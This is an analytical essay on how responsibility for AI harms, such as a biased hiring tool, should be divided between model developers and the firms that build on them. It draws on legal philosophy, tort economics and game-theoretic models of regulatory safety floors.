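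Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, identify another way a rule could fail. They study a regulator that sets a required level of openness *T*, from 0 to 1, and imposes a cost *p* on developers that fall short. (The EU's exemptions for some open-source models create a similar incentive.) The developer stays closed if

*p* < *T*(*δα*₁ + *α*₀ − *εα*₁ − *hα*₁).

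Here *α*₀ is the model's performance at release and *α*₁ is its performance after the practitioner improves it. The developer's share of revenue is *δ*, its gain in reputation from openness is *ε*, and the cost of hosting is *h*.

Suppose both performance figures are 1, *δ* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.15 and *h* is 0.01. The developer will then meet a required openness of 0.5 only if the penalty for not complying is at least 0.67, and a required openness of 0.8 only if the penalty is at least 1.07. With a penalty of 0.8, the developer would open the model if the requirement were 0.5. If it were 0.8, the developer would pay the penalty and keep the model closed, and the practitioner would gain nothing. If both the requirement and the penalty are too high, the developer may withdraw the model.

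### Moving the hiring tool to open weights

Lower capability is now a fairly weak reason for the hiring firm to avoid open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months since January. Willison reports that when Moonshot launched Kimi in October, it scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. These are general scores, so the firm would still have to check how well the model ranks applicants.

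Suppose the firm switches to an open-weight model and rents a cloud company's servers to run it. Its control table changes as follows.

| Component | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who else can undo or offset a change | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| General-purpose model | Changed: firm and anyone else with the weights | Changed: firm, with skill or hired help | Changed: nobody else, for the firm's copy | Changed: firm, for its own tool; nobody for everyone |
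| Developer's instructions and filters | Changed: firm, if it installs published ones | Changed: firm | Changed: nobody else | Changed: firm |
| System prompt | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Ranking code and cut-off | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Employer's settings | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Servers that run the model (new row) | Cloud company | Cloud company | Firm, by moving to another host | Cloud company |

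Eight of the original 24 cells change, all in the rows for the model and the developer's safeguards. The firm always controlled its prompt and ranking code, so it was already responsible for those. The model keeps the behaviour that the developer trained into its weights, but the filters that ran on the developer's servers are gone, so the firm now also has to decide which filters the tool needs.

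The new model may have a hiring gap of its own, so the firm has to run its 1,000 pairs again after the switch. If a gap remains, the firm can no longer give lack of access as the reason for not fixing it.

Suppose the firm starts using the new model in January. In March, the developer discovers that the model gives lower scores to names that signal group B and publishes repaired weights with a clear warning. The firm installs them in August. For January to March, the developer should answer for any bias that reasonable tests would have found before release, and the firm for any that its own pairs would have revealed. The firm needs a few weeks to test the repaired version, but if the warning reached it, it is responsible for most of the delay until August. If the developer had hosted the model, it could have replaced the faulty version for every customer in March, and the same delay would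 have been largely the developer's fault.

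## Choosing a rule for dividing responsibility

A firm that is slow to install a fix is easy to blame, because it controls its own copy of the model and knows about the fault. When a developer hosts the model, one company has the control and another has the knowledge. People who agree on every fact can then still disagree about who is responsible, usually because they are applying different rules. A rule may assign responsibility based on control, knowledge of the use, or intention. It may instead assign responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, or to the parties jointly.

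### The problem of many hands

Political theorists noticed the difficulty in government long before general-purpose models. Many officials contribute to a public decision in different ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands and rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the whole group. Neither answer accounts for what each person did and could have done.

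Thompson's alternative, detailed in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), is to apply two tests to each person. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal test determines only who is included, while how responsible they are depends on what they could have known and what else they could have done. Thompson wrote about individuals inside organisations, but the same tests can apply to companies in a supply chain.

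In 1994 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing and named four barriers to accountability: many hands, accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, illustrates her argument with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s.

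Assigning fault to an AI system can do harm because the system cannot pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports on mock jurors who divided fault among a victim, a user, the company that deployed an AI system and the system itself, then divided it again without the system. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 35% to the user and 55% to the company and its AI combined. Without the AI as an option, the participant gave the company only 30% and raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%. One participant's answers don't show how common this is, but they show how a company could benefit when people blame its software.

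### Control, and knowledge of the use

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a clear version of the rule that responsibility follows control. It treats a product built on someone else's model as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did, and whoever controls a layer can be liable when it fails. A document that names the hiring firm as owner of the whole tool would not by itself make the firm responsible for the developer's weights. The rule is attractive because only a party that controls a layer can fix it. It also stops a large company from using its standard terms to shift responsibility to a small customer.

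This rule is harder to apply when a failure involves more than one layer. Most of the hiring gap depended on the combination of the document reader and the model, which neither supplier controlled. The firm controlled it by choosing both components, so the rule works better if assembling the product counts as a separate layer.

Responsibility could instead fall on those who know how the model is used, because somebody has to decide what fair treatment means for a particular job, and the developer is badly placed to do so. But those people may have little power to act on what they know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that the organisations that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, yet they customise it in the settings where harm occurs.

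A rule based on knowledge could also reward people for staying ignorant. Thompson avoids this by accepting ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The hiring firm would have little claim to that excuse, since running 1,000 test pairs can cost less than $30 in model fees.

### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that one goal of accident law is to minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. His 2005 retrospective, *Neologisms Revisited*, says that one way to pursue this goal is to put the incentive on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile.

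Suppose 500 practitioners build on one model, and a fault in it gives each product an expected harm of $20,000 (the possible harm multiplied by its probability). The total is $10 million. The developer could spend $2 million on a fix that halves the harm in every product. Each practitioner could instead install a filter for $15,000 that prevents $8,000 of harm, or add a review step for $5,000 that prevents $12,000.

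| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | Harm left | Cost plus harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| Developer's fix | $2.0m | $5.0m | $5.0m | $7.0m |
| Filter at all 500 | $7.5m | $4.0m | $6.0m | $13.5m |
| Review step at all 500 | $2.5m | $6.0m | $4.0m | $6.5m |

If the filter is the only local option, the developer should clearly act, because the fix saves $3 million more than it costs, while each filter costs $7,000 more than it saves. If the review step is also available, the practitioners should act instead, because reviews at all 500 of them save $3.5 million more than they cost.

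The result is close and depends on how one measures cheapness. The developer's fix prevents $2.50 of harm per dollar spent and the review step prevents $2.40, so a regulator that ranked measures by return per dollar would still choose the developer. The result also depends on *N*, the number of practitioners using the model. The fix has a net benefit of $10,000*N* − $2 million, and the reviews have one of $7,000*N*. The fix is better once *N* exceeds about 667, because its cost stays the same however many products use the model. A practitioner is unlikely to know *N*, but the developer of a hosted model can count its customers.

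If both parties act, their savings can't simply be added, because $10,000 and $12,000 come to more than the whole $20,000 of harm. Suppose the review step catches 60% of the harm that remains after the fix. The two measures together then cost $4.5 million and leave $2 million of harm, for a total of $6.5 million. The review step alone has the same total, so Calabresi's sum gives no reason to prefer either plan, although the people harmed by the products would suffer half as much under the joint plan.

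The philosopher Jules Coleman objects to this kind of indifference in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005). He argues that Calabresi replaced the question of whether one person wronged another with the question of what society should do about accidents in general. When costs are summed, a dollar the developer spends counts the same as a dollar an applicant loses. But if the firm owed the applicant reasonable care and failed to provide it, the firm has a duty to repair the harm, even if someone else could have prevented it more cheaply. Coleman adds that the cheapest avoider may not be a party to the lawsuit. Calabresi concedes that his own book's treatment of justice was "quite inadequate".

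In practice, nobody outside the companies is likely to have figures like these. A court could use the Learned Hand test, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. Considered separately, the developer's fix and the review step each meet that description, so both parties could be at fault for doing nothing. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) prefers to make the party best placed to weigh the costs bear the loss, so that the court doesn't have to do the calculation itself.

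If a rule-maker doesn't even know who is best placed to decide, Calabresi's fallback is to put the loss on the "best briber", the party that can most easily find the right decision-maker and pay it to act. In the example, that is probably the developer, which deals with all 500 practitioners and could give a discount to those who add the review step. The practitioners would have to find one another and each contribute $4,000 to fund the fix. However, making the developer liable doesn't guarantee more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows in an economic model that a liable developer may just raise its access fees.

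*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same economics to AI supply chains and warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that a rule exempts from responsibility will tend to invest too little in preventing it. The cheapest-preventer rule is therefore most convincing when one party's precaution makes the others' precautions nearly worthless. In the example above, that is true of the filter but not of the review step.

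### Joint responsibility

Under joint responsibility, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any of the responsible parties, who then divide it among themselves. This suits a rejected applicant, who may know the employer's name but cannot work out what the reader, the model and the prompt each contributed.

The main objection is that a party with a small share of the fault may have to pay for one that has run out of money. Suppose an applicant loses $90,000, and a court puts 70% of the fault on the firm, 20% on the developer and 10% on the employer. If the firm has closed, the applicant could collect all $90,000 from the developer, or from the employer, which might be a small business.

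One compromise divides the missing share in proportion to fault. The developer would take on two-thirds of the firm's $63,000 and the employer one-third, so the developer would pay $60,000 in total and the employer $30,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites US statutes that divide uncollectible shares in this way. It also cites *Kress*, a case in which an injured driver who was 20% at fault absorbed twice as much of an insolvent party's share as a defendant who was 10% at fault. Applicants have usually done nothing wrong, so they would rarely have to absorb part of a missing share.

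Joint responsibility is a rule about compensation. It protects the applicant well but does not specify what the developer and the firm should each have tested or repaired.

### Responsibility that follows intention

The newest proposal is *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, October 2026). Hilbert starts from the fact that machine learning cannot begin until a person chooses an objective, the quantity that training will increase or decrease. Other people then choose the data, the setting and the instructions. An AI system's output therefore combines many people's intentions, which Hilbert sorts into five layers.

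| Layer | What people decide | Who decides it for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Objective | What training rewards | Developer and its investors |
| 1: Training and alignment | Data, design and corrections to behaviour | Developer |
| 2: Deployment | Purpose, audience, system prompt and safeguards | Firm |
| 3: Use | Particular instructions | Employer |
| 4: Duty of care | How to watch for harm and respond to it | Employer and firm |

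At each layer, Hilbert considers whether the conduct was a party's own and how specific its intention was (attribution), whether its choices caused a foreseeable kind of harm (causation), and what share of responsibility it should bear (apportionment). More specific intentions carry more blame, so purpose is the most blameworthy, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

Hilbert explains the grading with dice. The manufacturer of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the manufacturer of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for five rolls of one chosen number. For five of any number, it is about 0.08%.) A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer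 shapes the odds but doesn't choose the words that a user will see.

In hiring, Hilbert mentions a system from 2020 that automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59, which resembles the one-sided die. The invented firm's tool is more like a loaded die. Nobody chose to reject a particular applicant from group B, but that group had worse odds. Before the firm ran its test, it was at most negligent or reckless about the gap. After the test it knew the odds, so every later sale of the unchanged tool is more blameworthy.

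A strength of the scheme is that it directs attention to design choices that may not be apparent from a faulty output. One widely used type of healthcare algorithm gave sicker Black patients less access to extra care than White patients. Nobody intended the disparity, but it resulted from the designers' choice to have the algorithm predict costs instead of medical need.

The weakness is that intention decides less than the title suggests. Hilbert holds careless parties responsible based on what they should have known, which is close to the knowledge rule. Hilbert also finds human intention at every layer, so nearly everyone in the chain qualifies as responsible, and the result depends on how large each party's share is. Hilbert lists setting these shares in a supply chain with several companies as the first of four gaps in the framework. The others are proving fault inside an opaque model,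 harms that appear only after deployment, and the slowness of lawsuits.

One of Hilbert's suggestions for dividing responsibility comes from US pollution-cleanup law, where each contributor is liable for its share and has the burden of proving otherwise. This rule would suit AI supply chains because the developer has the best evidence about its own model. Where nobody can separate the contributions, Hilbert accepts joint liability.

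### Can a practitioner say that it could not change the model?

A practitioner without access to the weights is not to blame for leaving them unchanged, but still chose to use the model for a particular purpose. Thompson observes that officials who plead "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options. In Aristotle's example, a captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship still makes a decision. Judging a practitioner fairly therefore requires listing the options they realistically had.

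The hiring firm has several options. It can have the model only extract facts, such as licences and years of experience, and use its own code to rank the applicants. A name could then affect only the extraction, which the firm can check against the résumé. The firm can also have people review the results. Finally, it can refuse to sell the tool for jobs where a large gap remains, or refuse to sell it at all.

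Human review is an unreliable safeguard. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that New York City's law on hiring tools exempted those with human oversight, although studies show that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, note that people can check only a sample of a large system's output and may react too late. They consider oversight useful mainly for systematic faults, and only if someone detects the pattern.

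In the firm's original test, the tool rejected 790 of the 1,000 applications that signalled group B. To close the gap by review alone, reviewers would have to overturn 90 of those rejections, or about one in nine, without overturning any from group A. A reviewer who sees one rejection at a time cannot know this. The firm would do better to have reviewers judge a random sample of applications without seeing names or scores, and then compare their decisions with the tool's for each group.

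The firm might also say that if it did not sell the tool, a competitor would sell the same one. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for one seller, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible for a harm they all cause.

The practitioner's excuse is valid in some cases. A developer may change a hosted model overnight, and the firm needs a reasonable time to notice. Reasonable tests may also miss a fault. Refusing to sell isn't always the better choice, since employers might go back to recruiters who treat the groups even less equally. A firm that relies on this argument should measure the recruiters' gap between groups as well as its own.

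### Can a developer say that it could not foresee the use?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) give the best support for the developer's excuse in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. They argue that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair across all its uses, even with much better methods.

As part of their case, they cite an earlier proof that no non-trivial model can be fair on every set of data to which someone might apply it. For example, a model that shortlists everyone with a certain certificate selects two groups at the same rate in a city where 30% of each group holds it. In a city where 30% of one group and 15% of the other hold it, the model selects the second group at half the rate of the first.

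Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may need a model to disregard gender, while a doctor may need it to consider sex and pregnancy. Removing this information for the lender would make the model less useful to the doctor, and no current method can remove it only for the tasks that require it.

Finally, two components that are each fair can form an unfair system. Suppose an employer uses one model to check experience and another to check writing, and each passes 50 of every 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, the models mostly pass the same people, and 40 pass both checks. In group B, they tend to pass different people, and only 20 pass both. Both developers can truthfully report equal pass rates, yet the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's for the whole system is 0.50.

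These arguments show that a developer cannot guarantee fairness in every product, and it would be unreasonable to blame it for failing to do so. They don't rule out improvements for a particular use, and a developer that can't remove every gap might still halve the one in hiring. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their argument mathematically or measure how far a model could partly satisfy fairness standards in practice.

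Anthis and colleagues themselves call for standards of developer responsibility. They want companies to share information about how people use their models and how the models respond to real prompts, and to work with outside researchers, policymakers and the people affected. Companies can meet these duties without predicting every use.

The excuse also sets the standard of foresight too high. Hilbert argues that liability requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and Thompson holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable. Unequal treatment of job applicants is a foreseeable harm in this sense. The developer has a much better excuse when, say, a charity uses its model to rank families for emergency housing in a language the developer neither tested nor advertised.

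A developer might try to protect itself with terms that forbid using the model for hiring. An early proposal for the EU's AI Act, which Kretschmer and colleagues describe, would have spared developers some duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. A developer that bans hiring tools but whose records list hundreds of recruitment firms as customers would fail the second condition, because it has good reason to expect those firms to use the model for hiring.

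### A division based on information

Raman and colleagues respond to the same uncertainty by dividing the work of investigating it between providers, which make a general-purpose model available to others, and deployers, which build it into an application. These roles roughly match developers and practitioners here. Raman and colleagues decline to set a required outcome, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because the right outcome depends on the context.

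Under this scheme, providers should fix clear and egregious problems, study how their development decisions affect fairness later, and disclose which organisations use their models and in what fields. A provider that can't afford the research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. Deployers should disclose which social groups their users belong to, what people use the system for, and how it stores and uses personal history. Some of this information would go only to auditors or government agencies, since disclosing group membership can endanger people.

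Deployers should also run several kinds of test. Raman and colleagues classify tests by whether they run before or after deployment, use real or artificial data, and involve insiders or outsiders, which gives eight types. The hiring firm's 1,000 pairs are an internal test on artificial data before deployment. Such tests isolate the effect of a name well, but they can mislead if the artificial change does not match how people really differ. The firm therefore also needs to look at what happens to real applicants and let an outsider check.

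Raman and colleagues give providers mostly indirect duties because researchers do not yet understand how bias in a base model carries over to the products built on it. They also warn that removing bias can make a model less useful. For example, a model that cannot produce racist language may be unable to find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes. Raman and colleagues still hold providers responsible for harm that stems from their models, and they would expect more from companies with more resources.

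This is a sensible division of the investigative work, and it would supply some of the figures needed to apply the cheapest-preventer rule. But it doesn't settle who must act on the results. If the developer's research and the firm's tests both confirm the hiring gap, someone still has to decide which of them pays for the repair.

### Applying the rules to the hiring tool

Under all five rules, the firm is responsible if it sells the tool without the instruction that cut the gap from 9.0 points to 5.4. The firm controls the prompt, knows how the tool will be used, can add the instruction for almost nothing, contributes to the harm, and would be leaving the instruction out deliberately.

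The rules give different answers for the remaining 5.4 points. If further tests show that only a change to the weights would help, the control rule would tend to place responsibility on the developer, and the rule based on knowledge of the use would tend to place it on the firm. The result under the cost rule depends on how many other products have the same fault. Under the intention rule, the two would probably share responsibility, with the firm's share increasing now that it has seen the results.

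The most defensible approach is probably to use different rules for different decisions. Before harm occurs, cost is a good guide to which of the parties with enough control to make a repair should make it. Knowledge of how the finished product will be used is a better guide to who should test and restrict it. Once harm has occurred, the interests of the person harmed favour joint responsibility, because an applicant who has lost an interview should not have to wait while two companies argue about percentages. The companies can then divide the cost according to what each knew and could have done.

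Some faults will still fall outside both the developer's and the firm's responsibilities, such as a gap that appears only when the firm's settings are combined with a new version of the model. For such faults, Thompson recommends naming overseers in advance who must monitor how an organisation's parts fit together and recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if nobody does. Overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which Thompson admits is difficult because the people who know most about an organisation usually depend on it. The conflict is worse in a supply chain, because no employee of either company can see the whole system. The most likely candidate is an outside auditor with access to both companies, which would have to agree on that access before anything goes wrong.

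## Checking that a duty on one party does not weaken the other's effort

Suppose a regulator requires the hiring firm to bring its tool up to a minimum standard of fairness. The developer may then spend less on reducing bias in the model, because it knows the firm must make up any shortfall. A regulator applying the cheapest-preventer rule can miss this if it treats the other party's effort as fixed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model, in which each firm does whatever earns it the most while anticipating how the other will respond, to show that a weak rule for practitioners alone can make a product less safe than no rule.

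### How a safety floor can lower safety

In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the practitioner or both.
2. The two firms agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level *s*₀.
4. The practitioner raises it to *s*₁ and sells the product.

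Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Let *r* be the revenue per unit of safety, *δ* the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ the two firms' cost constants. The payoffs are

developer: *δrs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

practitioner: (1 − *δ*)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)².

Costs grow with the square of effort, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Without a rule, the practitioner adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/2*c*₁, however much the developer has invested. The developer knows this and invests *δr*/2*c*₀.

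If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the two firms split the revenue equally, each firm adds 0.25 to safety. Safety is then 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the practitioner alone. This looks harmless, since the product already exceeds it. But if the developer invests nothing, the practitioner has to supply all 0.49 itself and earns

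0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.2450 − 0.2401 = 0.0049.

That is just enough to keep it in the market. The developer earns 0.2450 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it invests nothing and safety falls to 0.49.

Without the floor, the developer could not profit from doing this, because the practitioner would still add only 0.25 and the developer would earn 0.125. The floor guarantees that the practitioner will make up the difference.

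A loss of 0.01 is tiny, but a somewhat lower floor would reduce safety more. A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor just above 0.375 would therefore cut safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer ignores the floor and safety stays at 0.5.

The equal split is only an illustration. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the firms choose the split that maximises their combined payoff once they know the floor. Safety again falls to 0.49, but the developer still invests 0.245. Its share of the revenue rises from 50% to almost 88%, which leaves the practitioner with no profit. A regulator who monitored only the developer's effort would see little change, because most of the effect is on the revenue split.

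### Floors for both firms

Suppose the regulator instead sets a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the practitioner. Each firm adds 0.5, and each earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.25. Safety doubles, and both firms earn a third more than they did without a rule.

The two firms could not have reached this result with a promise alone. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the practitioner would do better to add only 0.25, since it would earn 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.25² = 0.3125. That would leave the developer with 0.125, so it would not invest 0.5. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a *commitment device* here because each firm can invest knowing that the other must contribute its share.

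The table compares these rules with two others, using the same constants and an equal split.

| Floor | Developer adds | Practitioner adds | Safety | Developer earns | Practitioner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Practitioner 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| Practitioner 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
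| Developer 0.5, practitioner 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A strict floor for the practitioner alone also raises safety to 1. The backfiring result is therefore an argument only against weak downstream rules. Under the strict rule, however, the developer takes all the profit, and a practitioner that earns nothing may not stay in business.

Laufer and colleagues study games in which safety is a single number, costs are quadratic, and each firm gets some of the revenue. They prove that every such game has a safety floor for the practitioner alone, below the unregulated level, that makes the product less safe. They also prove that every such game has a pair of floors, slightly above what the firms would reach unregulated, that makes the product safer and both firms better off.

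In the example, the floors benefit both firms only if they are not too strict. If the developer's floor is *ε* above its unregulated level and the practitioner's is 2*ε* above the unregulated level of the product, each firm gains 0.5*ε* − *ε*². The gain is largest at *ε* = 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1. It falls to zero at *ε* = 0.5, and stricter floors leave both firms worse off than they would be without the rule.

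A token duty on the developer does not solve the problem either. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues treat the revenue split as fixed and let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They find that a rule can backfire when it covers only the practitioner or both firms, but not when it covers only the developer. In the example, adding a developer floor of 0.1 to the practitioner's 0.49 changes little: the developer invests 0.1 and earns 0.235, and safety is still 0.49. To solve the problem, the developer's floor would have to exceed about 0.24, nearly what it would have invested voluntarily.

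### Testing the assumptions

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares weak downstream rules to food inspection. If restaurants had to check every ingredient and large suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might relax their own controls. The article cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. The model's conclusions also depend on several simplifications.

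A hiring tool can be unfair, leak personal data or misread a licence, and a practitioner that can fix one of these problems may be unable to fix another. Treating safety as one number obscures this because it implies that either firm's work can replace the other's. To set a single minimum safety level, a regulator would also have to decide what gap in hiring rates between groups is as bad as one leaked résumé.

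The model also assumes that the firms' efforts add up, so the practitioner can never make the product less safe than the developer left it. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning often does make it less safe, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge the possibility in a footnote. This strengthens the case for testing the finished product, since checking only that the developer met its floor would miss damage done later.

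In the model, penalties are strict enough to guarantee compliance. Suppose instead that the expected fine for missing the 0.49 floor (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) is only 0.01. If the developer invested nothing, the practitioner would ignore the floor and earn 0.0525. The developer can prevent this by investing about 0.14, at which point the practitioner earns as much by complying as by ignoring the floor. The developer then earns 0.225. Weak enforcement therefore limits how far the developer can cut its effort, but the rule still lowers safety to 0.49.

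A regulator also has to know how safe the product would be without a rule, which nobody can observe once the rule is in force. This level can change as technology improves, so a floor that once raised safety can later reduce it if nobody updates the floor. For example, if both cost constants fell from 1 to 0.5, unregulated safety would rise from 0.5 to 1. A practitioner floor of 0.9 would have raised safety before the change, but afterwards it would hold safety at 0.9 instead of 1.

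### When the practitioner cannot buy more safety

The model assumes that a practitioner can always buy more safety if it is willing to pay, which is much less realistic when its ability to modify the AI is limited. Suppose safety costs the practitioner 100 times as much as before (*c*₁ = 100), with everything else unchanged. Without a rule, the practitioner adds only 0.0025, and the developer provides nearly all of the product's safety, about 0.25.

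The floor of 0.49 for the practitioner alone now has the opposite effect and nearly doubles safety. Because the practitioner can barely change the model, its duty becomes, in effect, a duty on the developer. The practitioner's share of the revenue is 0.245, which pays for only about 0.05 of safety, so it will leave the market unless the developer supplies the other 0.44. The developer does so because it still earns 0.245 − 0.4405² = 0.051 and would earn nothing if the practitioner left.

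The practitioner makes no profit, and this works only up to a floor of about 0.60, above which neither firm will make the product. The example also has only one practitioner, which brings in all of the developer's revenue. A real developer with thousands of customers might rather lose the hiring firms than retrain its model for them. The rule would then drive small firms out of the market without improving the model.

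A weak rule can reduce safety even when safety improvements are expensive for the practitioner. With a floor of 0.20, the developer cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0.17, and the practitioner spends its entire revenue to add the missing 0.03. Safety falls by about a fifth. A weak floor stops backfiring only if the practitioner's contribution has a limit that money cannot raise. If the practitioner can add at most 0.05 and already does so, the developer knows that nobody else can make up for a cut, so a weak floor gives it no reason to invest less.

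The hiring firm's own tests determine which case applies. If better prompts and more review can keep narrowing the gap at a rising cost, the developer can leave more of the work to the firm. If closing the remaining gap requires changing weights that the firm cannot access, a fairness floor that applies only to the firm will either put pressure on the developer or force the firm to withdraw its tool.

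### How other economic models differ

The backfiring model is based on an earlier one with no regulator. In that model, *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) has the firms agree on a revenue split and then invest in performance. In the paper's illustration, the developer brings performance to 21 and the practitioner raises it to 25. Of the revenue of 25, the developer gets 20 and the practitioner 5. Practitioners in this model improve the technology, sell it unchanged or stay out of the market. The practitioner may therefore free-ride on the developer's work, whereas under a weak safety floor the developer free-rides on the practitioner's.

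The earlier model also shows why a practitioner with little ability to change an AI model might accept a smaller share of the revenue. If each firm's payoff has a single peak as the split varies, the efficient agreements lie between the developer's best split and the practitioner's. With the costs from the last example (*c*₁ = 100), the practitioner does best by giving the developer almost half of the revenue. If it gave less, the developer would invest so little that both would be worse off.

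*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no backfiring in its model, where a floor for practitioners never reduces the developer's investment. The model has one developer and several competing practitioners, who bear the cost of accidents and can make them rarer by adding safety training data. If each practitioner wants the equivalent of 10 units of data and the developer supplies 4, the practitioner adds 6. A floor of 8 on the total changes nothing. With a floor of 12, the practitioner adds 8 and the developer still supplies 4.

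The paper attributes the difference to the backfiring model having simpler costs and not directly modelling competition and bargaining. The order of events probably also contributes. In *Market Incentives*, the firms negotiate fees after the developer has invested, so the developer can charge more for a model that saves its customers money. In the backfiring model, the split is already settled when the developer invests, and the developer gains nothing by lowering the practitioner's costs. A contract that pays the developer more for a safer model might therefore reduce the temptation to cut back.

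In *Market Incentives*, the developer may still invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Very strict floors can also drive the developer out of the market or lead practitioners not to use its model. The analysis assumes identical practitioners and perfect enforcement, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Neither this paper nor the backfiring paper tests its predictions against what real companies spend, so the disagreement between them remains theoretical.

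Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study the quality and price of AI products instead of their safety. One developer sells fine-tuning and hosted access to two competing practitioners. A practitioner that fine-tunes on *V* units of data raises its product's quality by *V*. Let *p* be the price of the product, *d* the demand for it, *p*_I the developer's charge per use and *p*_F its charge per unit of fine-tuning data. The profits are

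practitioner: (*p* − *p*_I)*d* − *p*_F*V* − *c*_V*V*²

developer, from each practitioner: *p*_I*d* + *p*_F*V* − *c*_F*V*²,

where *c*_V and *c*_F reflect the costs of preparing the data and of computing. Demand rises when a product is better or cheaper, especially in comparison with its rival.

Qian and colleagues find that stronger price competition can hurt consumers. It lowers prices, but it also reduces the profit from a better product, so practitioners fine-tune less. When fine-tuning is cheap, the loss of quality outweighs the lower prices. Computing subsidies, by contrast, are worth their cost only when fine-tuning is fairly cheap and the subsidy is not too large. Stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers, but it shifts profit from practitioners to the developer.

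These results provide little evidence about fairness to job applicants, because the consumers who buy a hiring tool are employers, and applicants do not appear in the demand equation. Publishing each tool's shortlist ratio could make practitioners compete on it if employers care about fairness, but if employers care only about speed and price, more competition could leave the hiring gap unchanged or widen it.

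### Checking a proposed duty on the hiring firm

Suppose a regulator proposes that every hiring tool must keep the ratio between groups' shortlist rates at 0.80 or higher, and places no duty on developers. The invented firm's tool has a ratio of 0.82 with its new instruction, so the rule is weak for this firm. Whether the rule could backfire depends on how much the developer now does about hiring bias and whether firms could replace that work.

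The firm can watch for a change by running its 1,000 pairs with both its original prompt and its current one after every model update. Suppose the ratio with the original prompt falls from 0.70 to 0.64, while the finished tool stays above 0.80 only because the firm has added more checks. The firm is then making up for a worse model. This doesn't prove that the developer has cut its effort, since an update can change hiring scores for many reasons. To find out, the regulator would need the developer's own test results and records of its work on bias, preferably from before the rule was announced.

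If the developer has been contributing, the regulator could add a floor for the model itself, such as a minimum ratio on a standard set of applications with a plain prompt. The floor should be at least close to what the developer already achieves, because a much lower one would let the developer cut back. The regulator should also ask hiring firms whether the fees they pay have risen, since a developer can pass on the burden of a rule by raising its prices without changing the model.

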